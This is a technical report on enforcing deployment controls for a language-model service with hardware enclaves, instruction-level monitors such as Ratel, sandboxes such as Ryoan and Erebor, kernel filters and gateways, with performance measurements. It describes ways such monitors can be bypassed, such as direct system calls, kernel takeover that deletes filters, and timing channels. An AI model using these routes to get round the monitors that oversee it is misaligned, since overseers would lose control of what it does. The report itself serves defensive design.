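Ratel registers a single primary handler with SGX, which receives every signal. The primary handler copies the signal's number into private memory and uses it to choose a secondary handler, which may belong to the engine or to the program. It also prepares a separate stack for the secondary handler, as the operating system normally would. When the secondary handler finishes, Ratel intercepts its return and sends it back through the primary handler. SGX then resumes the program where it stopped, as its rules require.

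Another signal can arrive while a handler is still running. Ratel allows two levels of nesting, and the processor aborts the enclave if a third signal arrives. This limit leaves only four combinations of handlers that the designers must reason about. Exceeding it is safe because an aborted enclave gives no unchecked answers.

This arrangement adds work every time execution enters or leaves. SGX, the engine and the program each need a separate data area for every thread, but the processor has only two registers that can point to these areas. Ratel stores the remaining pointers in the areas themselves and searches a short list to find the right one.

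### Changing permissions by moving the data

Most systems avoid making memory writable and executable at the same time, so that an attacker who writes data into a program cannot run it as code. A just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs, writes its instructions to a page and then asks the operating system to make the page executable. The first version of SGX does not allow a page's permissions to change in this way after the enclave launches.

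Ratel keeps a reserve of private pages that are readable, writable and executable from the start. When the program tries to change a page's permissions, Ratel moves the contents to the reserve and redirects later accesses there, so the permissions appear to the program to have changed. The interpreter for the statistics language R, which compiles code as it runs, worked under Ratel without modification.

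The reserve pages have broader permissions than the program requested. Cui and colleagues suggest either reserving separate pages for writing and executing, which would leave less memory for everything else, or checking each access in software, which would be slower. Outside an enclave, a compiler could map the same page at two addresses, one writable and one executable, but SGX's one-to-one mapping prevents this.

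The code cache also needs full permissions. This matters more for a monitor because its checks are in the cache, and a program that could write there could delete them. The hardware does not prevent this, so the engine has to rewrite the program's instructions to keep them from accessing the engine's memory. The monitor is tamper-proof only if that rewriting is correct.

### What a library operating system can miss

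Graphene-SGX instead runs a library operating system inside the enclave to supply many of the services that a program would normally request from the host. The program calls these services through a modified standard C library. Cui and colleagues found Graphene-SGX significantly faster than Ratel at handling system calls and signals, because many requests never leave the enclave. The two systems slowed file operations by similar amounts, since both have to copy the data.

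A library operating system can intercept only what passes through it. A program may contain direct system calls that bypass it, and an attacker who exploits a bug may replace the handlers that the library installed. Ratel intercepts both because it works on the program's instructions.

Data can also leave an enclave without a system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation, code in an enclave may access normal memory outside it. An attacker who took over the serving runtime could therefore copy a customer's prompt into public memory with ordinary store instructions, and the operator could read it there. This would defeat the gateway's purpose without opening a connection. A library operating system would not detect the copying. A monitor built on Ratel could, but only if it checked the address used by every store instruction.

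A company that can change its program may not have to choose between completeness and speed. *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* (Shinde, Cui and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of Ratel, describes a choice of "2 out of 3" among security, compatibility with existing software, and performance. Ratel gives up performance to run existing programs unmodified. A company that writes its own serving runtime could instead give up compatibility and design the runtime for an enclave from the beginning, with few system calls and no code generated at run time.

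Such a runtime would still have to copy data in and out of the enclave, because SGX requires it, but it would avoid much of the overhead of supporting arbitrary programs. Shinde and colleagues found that partial mediation adds modest performance overhead, while the "last mile" to full compatibility adds much more. But a redesigned runtime can still contain bugs, and translation would still intercept instructions that its developers never intended but that it might execute after an exploit.

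### How much software Ratel can run

Cui and colleagues collected 310 programs, including Linux utilities, benchmarks, databases and neural networks. Of these, 272 ran both on ordinary Linux and under unmodified DynamoRIO, and 208 of those also ran under Ratel. Ratel supports only 212 of Linux's 318 system calls, but these include 115 of the 121 that the test programs used.

Of the 64 failures, 49 occurred because Ratel does not support forking, in which a program creates a copy of itself as a new process. Cui and colleagues deliberately left it out, citing earlier arguments that forking is poorly suited to enclaves. This matters for AI because software that serves large models often runs a separate process for each GPU. Another 12 failures involved missing system calls or signals, and the remaining three programs ran out of memory.

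In a direct comparison on 75 programs, Graphene-SGX failed on 13 and Ratel on one. The comparison somewhat favors Ratel because it must have left out five benchmark programs that failed under Ratel because they used forking or shared memory. Ratel's only failure in the comparison was due to a memory limit, so those five cannot have been among the 75.

Ratel's test set included nine image-recognition networks, so it can run neural networks on an ordinary processor. The largest was a 140 MB program, a thousandth the size of the example model's weights. An enclave on the test machine could address at most 64 GB, less than half of what those weights would need.

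Ratel's trusted computing base inside the enclave has 277,803 lines of code. Intel's supporting software accounts for 147,928 lines, DynamoRIO for most of the rest, and Ratel's own code for only 6,553. Cui and colleagues describe the total as comparable to that of other SGX frameworks, which have between 100,000 and a million lines.

Ratel's monitor is very large by Anderson's standard, though. GCOS III, which Anderson judged too big to analyse, had about as many machine instructions as the monitor has lines of code, and a line usually compiles to more than one instruction. Ratel keeps the host operating system out of the trusted base, but its monitor would be hard to prove correct. The project page describes Ratel as a research prototype to be used at one's own risk.

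### Which programs the threat model covers

Cui and colleagues assume that the host is hostile and that the program is benign and unaware of Ratel, although an attacker may exploit the program through its inputs and then run malicious code. They warn that malicious code can easily detect Ratel, which makes it unsuitable for analysing software that tries to evade analysis.

These assumptions fit the example service if an auditor has read the source code of both the serving runtime and the monitor. The runtime may have a bug that a carefully written prompt can exploit, but nobody wrote it to defeat the monitor. If the company keeps the runtime secret and shows the auditor only the monitor, the assumptions fail, because the party whose promise is in doubt wrote the runtime. A tool that runs code written by the model raises the same problem. In either case, the monitor would have to withstand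 code written with full knowledge of how the translation works, which is more than Ratel offers.

Even with a benign program, Ratel provides a way to intercept instructions but leaves the security policy to others. Cui and colleagues write that a complete system would also need, among other things, encryption for files outside the enclave, defences against side-channel leaks, and a way to verify code that the program loads or generates after launch. They also removed DynamoRIO's support for plug-ins to reduce the amount of trusted code. Ratel keeps 25 of the engine's 26 built-in options, but these mostly configure and log the engine's work, so a developer who wanted to enforce the five deployment controls would have to build them into the engine.

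### What SGX2 changes

SGX2, Intel's second version of SGX, relaxes the rule that an enclave's layout is fixed at launch. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a running enclave can gain and lose pages, and their permissions can change. The enclave has to accept each new page before using it, so the host cannot add one unnoticed. The enclave can also turn ordinary pages into thread entry pages after launch, so its number of threads no longer has to be fixed in advance.

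Cui and colleagues expect these changes to let Ratel allocate memory as needed and make its code cache execute-only. In the 2021 version of their paper, they wrote that SGX2 still prevented adding or removing a page's execute permission, but they dropped this claim from the later version.

Protecting the cache would still depend on the host's kernel, because an enclave cannot restrict a page's permissions without the kernel running the necessary instructions. The monitor would have to confirm that the change had taken effect before relying on it. The engine would also need writable space whenever it translated new code.

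SGX2 leaves the other restrictions largely in place. Memory is still either private or public, enclaves cannot share private pages, and each private address has its own physical page. Execution can still enter an enclave only at designated points, though the enclave can now add some of these itself. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Ratel's design applies to SGX2 as well.

*SEV-Step* (2023) describes AEX-Notify, a separate extension released by Intel in 2022 that lets an interrupted enclave run its own handler before resuming at the interrupted instruction. A monitor could use this to detect an interruption, but it would still depend on the host to learn the cause. *SIGY* (2024) describes attacks in which the host sends an enclave fake signals, and finds that AEX-Notify does not completely stop them. Ratel's primary handler also gets the signal number from the host, so a monitor built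 on Ratel would need its own way to check whether the event had really happened.

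## Estimating the cost of instruction-level monitoring for neural networks

Ratel slows some programs more than others. Neural networks look like a favourable case because they mostly do arithmetic and make few system calls. Cui and colleagues published measurements for nine image classifiers in 2021. Their machine had first-generation SGX with 128 MB of protected memory, of which enclaves could use about 90 MB, so the results are out of date. They still help to separate the overhead caused by SGX's design from the overhead specific to that machine.

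Cui and colleagues ran each program five times in three settings: directly on Linux, under DynamoRIO without an enclave, and in Ratel. They subtracted the time Ratel took to create the enclave, load the engine and the program, and shut everything down, because a server does these things only once.

### ResNet-50 and the other classifiers

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, took 5.09 seconds on Linux, 7.64 seconds with translation alone and 11.81 seconds in Ratel. Translation added 2.55 seconds and the enclave added another 4.17, for a total overhead of 132%. The table gives the same measurements for all nine networks. The memory column includes Ratel itself, which uses well over 200 MB even for a tiny program.

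| Network | Memory in Ratel (MB) | Linux (s) | Translation only (s) | Ratel (s) | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 237 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 2,500% |
| SqueezeNet | 242 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 178% |
| ResNet-110 | 270 | 0.34 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 621% |
| VGG-19 | 346 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 2.44 | 270% |
| WideResNet | 564 | 19.25 | 20.02 | 55.38 | 188% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 575 | 9.76 | 11.38 | 16.33 | 67% |
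| ResNet-50 | 606 | 5.09 | 7.64 | 11.81 | 132% |
| Inception-v3 | 657 | 11.39 | 13.25 | 24.63 | 116% |
| DenseNet | 752 | 3.74 | 7.25 | 12.90 | 245% |

The percentages can be misleading. LeNet's 2,500% overhead is a quarter of a second added to a job that takes a hundredth of a second. LeNet even ran faster in Ratel than under translation alone, because Cui and colleagues deducted the time SGX takes to create the enclave, which includes loading the program. The enclave added similar amounts of time to DenseNet (5.65 seconds) and ResNeXt-29 (4.95 seconds), but their overheads were 245% and 67%, mainly because ResNeXt-29 took much longer on Linux and needed less translation.

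### How much of the translation cost recurs

Translation added between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds to every network, although their running times on Linux ranged from 0.01 to 19 seconds. WideResNet ran longest and slowed by only 4%. This would be expected if most of the added time came from translating each block of code the first time it ran. The amount of code also seems to matter. Translation added 3.51 seconds to DenseNet, which has 12,551 lines of source code, and 0.82 seconds to SqueezeNet, which has 914. A language-model server runs the same code for every token, so a few extra seconds at start-up would hardly matter.

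NAMD, a molecular simulation in the same set of tests, also mainly calculates, but its running time rose from 8.13 seconds on Linux to 18.86 under translation alone. Its source code is only about a third longer than ResNet-50's, so first-time translation is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Neural networks probably do better because they spend most of their time in small loops of matrix arithmetic. A serving runtime also schedules requests, converts text to tokens and manages memory, and the slowdown in that code may be closer to NAMD's than to WideResNet's.

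### Boundary crossings or memory

The enclave itself could slow a network in two main ways. The program has to leave the enclave to make system calls, and it has to work in encrypted memory that may be too small for it.

ResNet-50 made 26,591 calls out of the enclave. In separate tests, Ratel took about 7 microseconds for a simple call that it passed to the host, such as writing to a file or reading the clock. At that rate, ResNet-50's calls would have taken about 0.19 seconds, less than 5% of the 4.17 seconds that the enclave added.

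Even that figure is probably too high. Most of the networks made between 26,000 and 28,000 calls, but a trivial program that generates random numbers made 25,863, only about 700 fewer than ResNet-50. Nearly all the networks' calls must therefore come from work Ratel does for any program, much of it during the start-up that Cui and colleagues excluded from their timings. Memcached, which stores data in memory and answers requests over a network, made 1,021,241 calls. At 7 microseconds each, those would take about 7 seconds of processor time, spread over four worker threads.

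Memory use explains the results better. When an enclave outgrows its protected memory, the system has to encrypt some of its pages, move them to ordinary memory and bring them back when the program needs them. All nine networks used more than 90 MB. For the three that used less than 275 MB, Ratel took between 47% less time and 24% more time than translation alone. For the six that used more than 345 MB, it took 43% to 177% more time.

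Other tests on the same machine support this. The database SQLite slowed noticeably once its data outgrew the protected memory. A benchmark that read memory in 4 KB blocks ran about as fast in Ratel as under translation alone, but with 4 MB blocks it lost 57% of its speed. The small blocks fit easily in the processor's cache, while a 4 MB block fills it and forces more traffic through encrypted memory. Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to allocating and copying large blocks inside the enclave, which is also a memory cost. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) likewise found a marked change in behaviour when programs outgrew the protected memory.

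Size alone does not predict the slowdown, however. WideResNet used slightly less memory than ResNeXt-29, but the enclave added 35 seconds to its run and only 5 to ResNeXt-29's. How often a network returns to the same data presumably also matters. Counts of page faults, which occur when a program needs a page that isn't in place, don't help to break down the slowdown either. The random-number program recorded about 271,000 of them, twice as many as ResNet-50, yet finished in about 0.3 seconds. The evidence is strong that memory slowed these networks more than crossings did, but it does not separate the effect of paging from the effects of encryption and copying.

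### What the classifiers leave out

Cui and colleagues did not test language models or GPUs. Their classifiers also don't stream output, as a language model can. Streaming requires more system calls, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the example service ran on a CPU and made a separate call for each token, the calls would use 7% of one core at 10,000 tokens a second.

Threads are a more serious omission, because language-model inference on a CPU uses dozens of cores. On a set of multi-threaded programs, Ratel's average slowdown relative to translation alone rose from 3% with one thread to 160% with 16. Much of the increase came from Ratel's spinlocks. In one graphics program, eight threads spent a total of about 423 seconds waiting for locks in Ratel, compared with half a second under translation alone. A runtime whose threads rarely compete for a lock would slow down much less.

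The timings also exclude deployment controls. They measure the overhead of being able to intervene at every instruction, but not the overhead of checking anything there. To stop a compromised runtime from copying prompts into public memory, the monitor would have to check each store instruction's destination address and repeat the check on every loop iteration. Nobody has measured the overhead of these checks for a language model in an enclave.

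### From 90 megabytes to 512 gigabytes

The example model's 140 GB of weights are more than 1,500 times the size of the protected memory available to Ratel. On that machine, nearly every weight would have to be paged in for every token.

Cui and colleagues predicted that larger protected memory would remove this bottleneck, and current server chips have far more of it. According to Intel, SGX could protect at most 256 MB before the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, and can now protect up to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB in a machine with two. The older chips checked memory with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that could cover only a limited amount because it relied on structures inside the processor. Intel replaced it with AES-XTS encryption, which needs no such tree.

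The increase does not apply to every chip. Some fourth-generation Xeons can protect only 128 GB, and some fifth-generation ones only 128 or 64 GB, so the weights would not fit on any one of these chips. Storing each weight in 8 bits would reduce the file to 70 GB, and 4 bits to 35 GB, but the monitor's list of approved weights would have to include the smaller file. Intel lists 512 GB for every Xeon 6 processor in its catalogue of SGX chips, and the weights would take up 27% of that.

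The rest of the memory has to hold the runtime and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the length of each conversation and the number of customers. This working memory can be much larger than the weights. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters in a TDX virtual machine. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights took up about 4 GB, but the process used up to 24.4 GiB.

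With enough memory, generation speed is limited by how fast the processor can read it. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, put the memory bandwidth of modern server CPUs at up to 500 GB a second. To produce one token with a model like the example, the processor has to read essentially all 140 GB of weights, which takes at least 0.28 seconds at that speed. A single customer would therefore get at most 3.6 tokens a second, with or without an enclave. A 7-microsecond system call is about one forty-thousandth of the time per token.

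Some Intel server chips have high-bandwidth memory, which would suit this work, but Intel notes that SGX cannot use it for protected memory.

### Language models in SGX and TDX

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed measurements of language models in CPU enclaves. They ran Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in both SGX and TDX. For SGX they used Gramine, the current name of Graphene-SGX. Their results therefore include the overhead of a library operating system but not of instruction-level translation.

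The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one 32-core processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. The throughput tests processed six requests at a time and kept four candidate continuations for each, while the latency tests processed one request with one continuation. Compared with running directly on the machine, SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead and TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from running in a virtual machine, since an ordinary one without protection already added 1.8% to 5.4%. Every set-up produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, the benchmark used for keeping up with a human reader.

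The choice of software affected speed more than the enclave did. Outside any enclave, the fastest inference library tested was about twice as fast as a popular alternative. It uses Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions on recent Intel chips that multiply blocks of numbers at once. In TDX with 8-bit weights, the overhead fell from 9–11% to 6% or less once the batch reached 64 requests, because the processor did more arithmetic for each piece of data it read from memory.

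Running across two processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. Each processor reads its own memory faster than the other's, so software normally places data close to the cores that use it. SGX presents all the memory as one block, which can leave all the data in one processor's memory, and TDX ignored the placement that Chrapek and colleagues requested. The processors also encrypt data that travels between them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit in one processor's memory in their set-up, and it missed the 200-millisecond target.

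Two smaller studies report absolute speeds. Dong, Feng and Wang (2025), in *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design*, tested small models in a TDX virtual machine with 62 cores. Li and colleagues used a TDX virtual machine with only eight virtual CPUs.

| Study | Model | Enclave | Batch size | Speed in the enclave | Enclave overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
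| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | SGX | 6 (throughput), 1 (latency) | under 200 ms per token | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | TDX | 6 (throughput), 1 (latency) | under 200 ms per token | 5.5–10.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 7B | TDX | not stated | 6.4 tokens/s | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | TDX | 1 | 3.3 tokens/s | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | TDX | 1 | 2.0 tokens/s; 15.1 s per reply | not measured |

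The 25% figure deserves little weight. In the same study, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ran at 25.7 tokens a second inside TDX and 10.3 outside. Dong and colleagues suggest that TDX uses the processor more efficiently, but encrypting memory should not make a program more than twice as fast. A mismatch between the two set-ups is more likely. Li and colleagues found that the attested connection and related checks added about a quarter of a second per request. They compared their service with the same software running directly in the same enclave, so their results don't measure the overhead of TDX itself.

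These speeds suggest that a CPU enclave suits small, lightly used models. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, generating text with the 7-billion-parameter model in small batches cost up to twice as much on a confidential GPU as in a CPU enclave, but the difference disappeared at around 128 requests. They also found that throughput for 16-bit weights stopped improving at a batch of around 512. The example service needs 10,000 tokens a second from a model ten times as large. If the same batch limit held for that model, a CPU enclave would generate at most about 1,800 tokens a second, with 512 customers each receiving 3.6. The service's safety classifier, which could be much smaller, is a more realistic candidate for a CPU enclave.

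### Which restrictions still matter

Adding WideResNet's 4% overhead for translation to the 6% that Chrapek and colleagues measured for SGX gives a rough estimate of 10% for complete interposition on a modern CPU, before any policy checks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a language model's code behaves like WideResNet's, that its threads seldom wait for locks, and that the model fits on one processor. If translation slowed the runtime as much as it slowed NAMD, the total overhead would be around 150%.

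The estimate also assumes that the translator can handle the instructions that make CPU inference fast. When Chrapek and colleagues ran a model with 8-bit weights without AMX, latency overhead rose to as much as 1,700%, because their software had no efficient substitute. Translators can lag behind new hardware. Ratn (2022) reported in *avx512 vnni support*, a message to DynamoRIO's user group, that a program had crashed on an instruction for 8-bit neural-network arithmetic. Derek Bruening, one of DynamoRIO's creators, expressed surprise in his reply and pointed to the code that a developer would have to update to add an instruction. A company would need to test its own runtime under the translator before relying on it.

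Of the five restrictions in SGX's design, the ban on sharing private memory still limits a CPU-served model most. Two runtime processes in separate enclaves cannot share one private copy of the weights, so each needs its own 140 GB copy. The ban also contributes to Ratel's slow locks, but Gramine's 6% overhead on a 32-core processor suggests that an enclave can run a multi-threaded model without such a large slowdown.

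The split between private and public memory affects speed much less, because prompts and answers are small. The service must copy 140 GB of weights into the enclave, which would take about 90 seconds at the slowest copying speed in Ratel's memory tests, but it does this only at startup. The fixed layout is also a minor problem for a server that loads one known model and can reserve memory for its key-value cache in advance. The rule that each private address has its own physical page mainly affects runtimes that generate code as they run.

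Fixed entry points make signal handling slow. Ratel took 82 microseconds to handle each signal, compared with about 1 microsecond on Linux, but even 100 signals a second would take less than 1% of one core's time.

For a model that fits on one processor, SGX can now support complete interposition without a prohibitive slowdown, provided that the translator supports the runtime and the policy checks add little overhead. The CPU's limited speed is the larger obstacle. A company that needs 10,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model will use GPUs, and a translator that rewrites CPU instructions cannot intercept the instructions that run on the GPUs.

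## Choosing the layer at which the monitor intercepts

Software at several levels could check the five deployment controls, which concern weights, answers, customers and connections. For example, when the serving runtime sends a customer a 400-byte answer, an instruction translator such as Ratel observes a series of memory writes followed by a system call. A filter in the operating system receives only the system call's number, the connection it uses and the length of the data. A gateway, the program that handles all of the service's network traffic, receives the text and can identify the customer it is for.

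If the runtime sends 400 bytes of the weights instead, the translator and the filter observe almost the same thing as before, but the gateway might detect that the bytes are not prose. If the runtime writes the weights to a file, nothing reaches the gateway, but both lower layers can stop the write. A monitor at a lower layer misses fewer operations but has less information about what each one means. A service with several kinds of rule will probably need monitors at more than one layer.

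### Checking the code before it runs

Ratel rewrites a program while it runs. A sandbox can instead check a program's machine code when it loads and refuse any program that could escape. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) used this method in a sandbox for SGX so that people could send private data, such as genetic records, to a service whose code they had not read, on a machine they did not control. This design covers a case that Ratel does not, where the company keeps its runtime secret and may have written it to defeat the monitor.

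Ryoan builds on Native Client, Google's sandbox for compiled programs. The service provider compiles its program, called a module, in Native Client's format. A request then goes like this:

1. SGX measures Ryoan and produces a quote, which the user checks. The quote covers the sandbox but not the module.
2. Ryoan checks that the company named in the user's specification signed the module.
3. A validator disassembles the module. It accepts the code only if every jump goes to a permitted place, every memory access stays within the module's own region, and no instruction makes a system call directly or changes the enclave.
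4. The module initialises itself, with access to files and the network.
5. Ryoan reads the user's whole request and passes it to the module. From this point the module can make no calls to the host. Ryoan gives it temporary files and extra memory from inside the enclave.
6. The module produces its output. Ryoan pads or cuts this to a length that depends only on the length of the input, then encrypts and sends it.
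7. Ryoan restores the module's memory to its state before the request.

The padding stops a hostile module from encoding the user's data in the length of its answer, but the module can still encode data in its finishing time. If Ryoan allowed only eight possible finishing times, the timing would reveal log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request. The prototype does not restrict finishing times, but a module can leak data this way only once per request.

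Restoring a module's memory is much faster than restarting the module. In one test, a virus scanner took about 24 seconds to load its database and an eighth of a second to scan an email. Ryoan saves a copy of the initialised module and then restores only the pages that a request changed, which takes under 10 milliseconds. The reset also prevents one customer's prompt from influencing another's answer through the module's memory. Schneider's halting monitor could not enforce that property exactly, but Ryoan enforces a stricter rule that implies it.

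Ryoan lets users approve a chain of modules with one-way links between them. Hunt and colleagues used this to combine a spam filter with a virus scanner. A model service could link a prompt classifier to the model and the model to an answer classifier, so that the model could reach the customer only through the answer classifier. But Ryoan cannot verify that a module does what its maker claims, and the prototype identifies modules by the key that signed them. A company could sign an empty classifier with the same key, so for this purpose Ryoan would have to check the module's hash.

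The confined programs ran 27% slower for image recognition, 48% for email, 91% for translation and 419% for a health analysis that did only about a millisecond of work per request. These figures are partly estimates, because Ryoan needs SGX2 and Hunt and colleagues did not have it. They inserted delays to represent its new instructions, assuming each would take a tenth as long as entering and leaving the enclave. If each took just as long, the email test would slow by another 25%.

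The 70-billion-parameter model would not fit in this design, because Native Client gives a module 4 GB of address space and the weights need 140 GB. Ryoan also releases each answer whole, which rules out streaming. It isolates customers by resetting after each request, whereas a fast serving runtime processes many customers' requests together. A small safety classifier is a better match, since its output is short and has a fixed length.

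### Library operating systems

Gramine, the library operating system used for the SGX speeds reported earlier, can also serve as a monitor. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) describes running PyTorch in Gramine without major changes to the code. Gramine's configuration file, the manifest, sets the enclave size, the thread count, the program to start, the files it may use and the source of any decryption keys. The manifest amounts to a policy, and the enclave's measurement covers it.

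The manifest can enforce the rule on approved weights if the company lists the files correctly. Gramine compares each file marked "trusted" with a hash in the manifest, but does not check files marked "allowed". If a company listed its weights as allowed, the operator could replace them without changing the measurement. *Fortify Your Foundations* mistakenly describes trusted files as the ones that load without integrity checks.

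SCONE gives the program a modified C library that encrypts its file and network data and passes most system calls to the host. Occlum can run several processes inside one enclave, which helps with software that starts a process for each task.

A library operating system is a reasonable monitor only for a runtime that auditors have read and that no prompt can exploit, because code that has taken over the program can bypass the library.

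### What a confidential virtual machine changes

Most of SGX's compatibility problems arise because the operating system is outside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine has its own kernel inside, so processes can share memory, change page permissions, fork and receive signals as usual. Private and public memory are still distinct at the virtual machine's boundary, but the kernel copies data between them, so programs don't have to handle it. Chrapek and colleagues ran DeepSpeed, a framework that spreads a model over several processors, on ordinary Linux under TDX. They found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, though it does not automatically provide some of the protections that Gramine does.

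The disadvantage is the size of the kernel. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Linux has more than 31 million lines of code and that hundreds of vulnerabilities are discovered in it every year. Any one server uses only part of that code, but even that part is far too large to analyse completely, which Anderson required for a monitor.

A smaller kernel would help. *Gramine-TDX* (2024) turns Gramine into a kernel for TDX virtual machines, with a binary about 50 times smaller than a typical Linux kernel's. Programs that mainly use the processor and memory ran 1–25% slower on it. The main model needs GPU drivers, which manufacturers write for full operating systems, so a small kernel is more promising for a gateway or a classifier that runs on a CPU.

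### Filters in the guest kernel

Linux already has several ways to restrict a program, including seccomp. A process gives the kernel a small filter, which the kernel runs before every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Neither the process nor any process it starts can later remove the filter.

Many system call arguments are memory addresses, such as the location of a file name, and a seccomp filter cannot read what is stored there. Even if it could, another thread might change the name between the check and the call. Landlock, a newer feature, handles file paths, so a process can use it to limit itself to, say, reading one directory and writing nowhere. The kernel applies the rule when the process opens a file, so files that are already open stay usable, as with the Unix file descriptors described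 earlier.

Resource limits cap totals, such as the memory or processor time a group of processes may use, or the size of a file a process may write. They count by process, not by customer, so they cannot enforce the token cap.

The example service's runtime could combine these features by opening a channel to the gateway, restricting itself to reading the weights directory, and then installing a seccomp filter that refuses new connections. The filter would also have to refuse io_uring, which lets programs queue file and network operations in memory shared with the kernel, because seccomp does not check queued operations individually. Even then, the runtime could send any bytes over the channel, including weights.

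The kernel enforces all these restrictions, so they work only while the kernel is uncompromised. Suppose a prompt exploits a bug in the runtime and lets an attacker run code there. The seccomp filter limits which system calls that code can make, and therefore which kernel bugs it can reach. But if one of the permitted calls has an exploitable flaw, the attacker can take over the kernel, delete the filter, change the monitor's memory and read the gateway's keys, all without changing the enclave's measurement.

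Attackers can sometimes attack the kernel directly, without going through the runtime. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* gives three examples of past flaws that allowed this.

Security companies once avoided this weakness by putting the monitor in the hypervisor, beneath the kernel it watched. Uesugi and Kourai (2026) point out in *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF* that memory encryption now prevents this, so monitoring tools need an agent inside the virtual machine. Even without memory encryption, the hypervisor would be a poor place for a deployment monitor because the operator controls it.

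### A more privileged layer inside the virtual machine

On AMD's processors, a monitor can run beneath the kernel but inside the enclave. According to KVM Forum's *SEV SNP Confidential Guest Services with SVSM* (2022), an SEV-SNP virtual machine can divide its memory among four privilege levels, from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. Software at level 0 controls which memory the other levels may read, write or execute, and these limits apply even to a kernel.

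Veil runs a monitor at privilege level 0 and Linux at level 3. A virtual processor's level is fixed, so Veil makes several copies of each processor and has the hypervisor switch between them. A switch takes about 7,100 processor cycles, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary exit to the hypervisor on an unprotected machine. Linux rarely calls the monitor after it has started, so ordinary programs slowed by less than 2%. Programs that Veil shielded from the kernel slowed by between 4.9% and 63.9%, because each of their system calls requires switching levels.

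By these figures, the monitor could probably check every token. At 10,000 tokens a second and two switches per token, switching would use about 143 million cycles a second, or 5% of one 3 GHz core. Checking every memory access this way would be far too slow.

Veil's monitor and the services built on it total about 4,100 lines of code. One of the services prevents changes to the kernel's code, and another keeps logs that a compromised kernel cannot edit, which would be useful to an auditor. When Ahmad and colleagues tried to overwrite the monitor's page tables from the kernel, the virtual machine halted.

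Veil protects memory but does not check what ordinary programs send. *Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) presents Cabin, which uses the same privilege levels as Veil to confine a program and filter its system calls. Routing a call through the filter took several times as long as an ordinary call, but the two application benchmarks slowed by only about 5% and 10%.

Developers outside universities are building such layers too. KVM Forum's *COCONUT-SVSM* describes an open-source layer, written in Rust, that had about 11,500 lines of code in 2023. Researchers have formally verified another, which comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement than any full kernel is likely to.

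Intel's equivalent is TD partitioning, in which a TDX virtual machine runs smaller virtual machines inside itself under a privileged layer. On either company's chips, the approach needs hypervisor support. Cloud providers may also have taken the most privileged level for their own services, in which case a tenant cannot install a monitor there.

Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, found a way around this on TDX. Their monitor and the Linux kernel run in the same hardware mode, but only the monitor can execute the few instructions that control page tables, memory sharing with the host, and attestation. They replaced those instructions in the kernel's source code with calls to the monitor. The arrangement depends on the order of events at start-up:

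1. The virtual machine starts with only its firmware and the monitor, and the quote covers both.
2. The monitor scans the kernel's code for the forbidden instructions and refuses to load it if it finds any.
3. The monitor makes the kernel's code unwritable and the rest of the kernel's memory non-executable, so the kernel cannot bring the instructions back.
4. The monitor places the service's program in a sandbox with a version of Gramine. Once a customer's data arrives, the monitor kills the sandbox if it makes any system call except through one approved channel for input and output.

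A call to the monitor takes 1,224 cycles, less than a quarter of the time for a trip to the hypervisor. But the kernel has to make one whenever it changes a page table, so each change takes 1,345 cycles instead of 23. Programs that allocate a lot of memory slow down most. Across five realistic services, the overhead was between 4.5% and 13.2%. It was highest for llama.cpp, a program for running language models on CPUs, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Gramine alone accounted for 4.5 of those 13.2 percentage points.

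Erebor's sandboxes can share one read-only copy of the weights, which removes the SGX restriction that matters most for a model on a CPU. Sharing cut the memory for eight copies of llama.cpp from about 36 GB to about 8 GB. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that shared memory holds no secrets, so a company that wants to hide its weights from a compromised kernel would also need to protect that memory.

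The example service faces larger obstacles to using Erebor. Zhang and colleagues exclude GPUs and other accelerators, and their prototype disables loadable kernel modules, which is how GPU drivers are usually packaged. They also assume that the provider delivers the service correctly and only wants to steal customers' data, so their threat model doesn't cover a provider that skips the safety classifier. But all of the sandbox's input and output passes through the monitor's channel, so a developer could require the classifier's approval there.

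### A gateway on the only network path

The enclave that Xie and colleagues built to relay requests to model providers shows what a gateway can guarantee. Its measured image includes the list of permitted destinations. The operator's software picks one by name and cannot supply an address. The prototype lists three destinations, so the choice can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request.

Xie and colleagues' gateway is only a starting point for a monitor, because it passes text on unchanged and enforces no token cap. It extracts the token counts and reports them to the operator's host, which keeps the accounts. They kept the gateway simple so that clients could audit it. By the same broad counting method, it has 1,236 lines of code, while the closest open-source gateway, which also selects providers and handles payments, has 10,434. A gateway that enforced the classifier rule and the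 token cap would need more code and would have to store each customer's count across restarts. Their design avoids keeping data across restarts so that the host cannot restore an old copy of the enclave's data.

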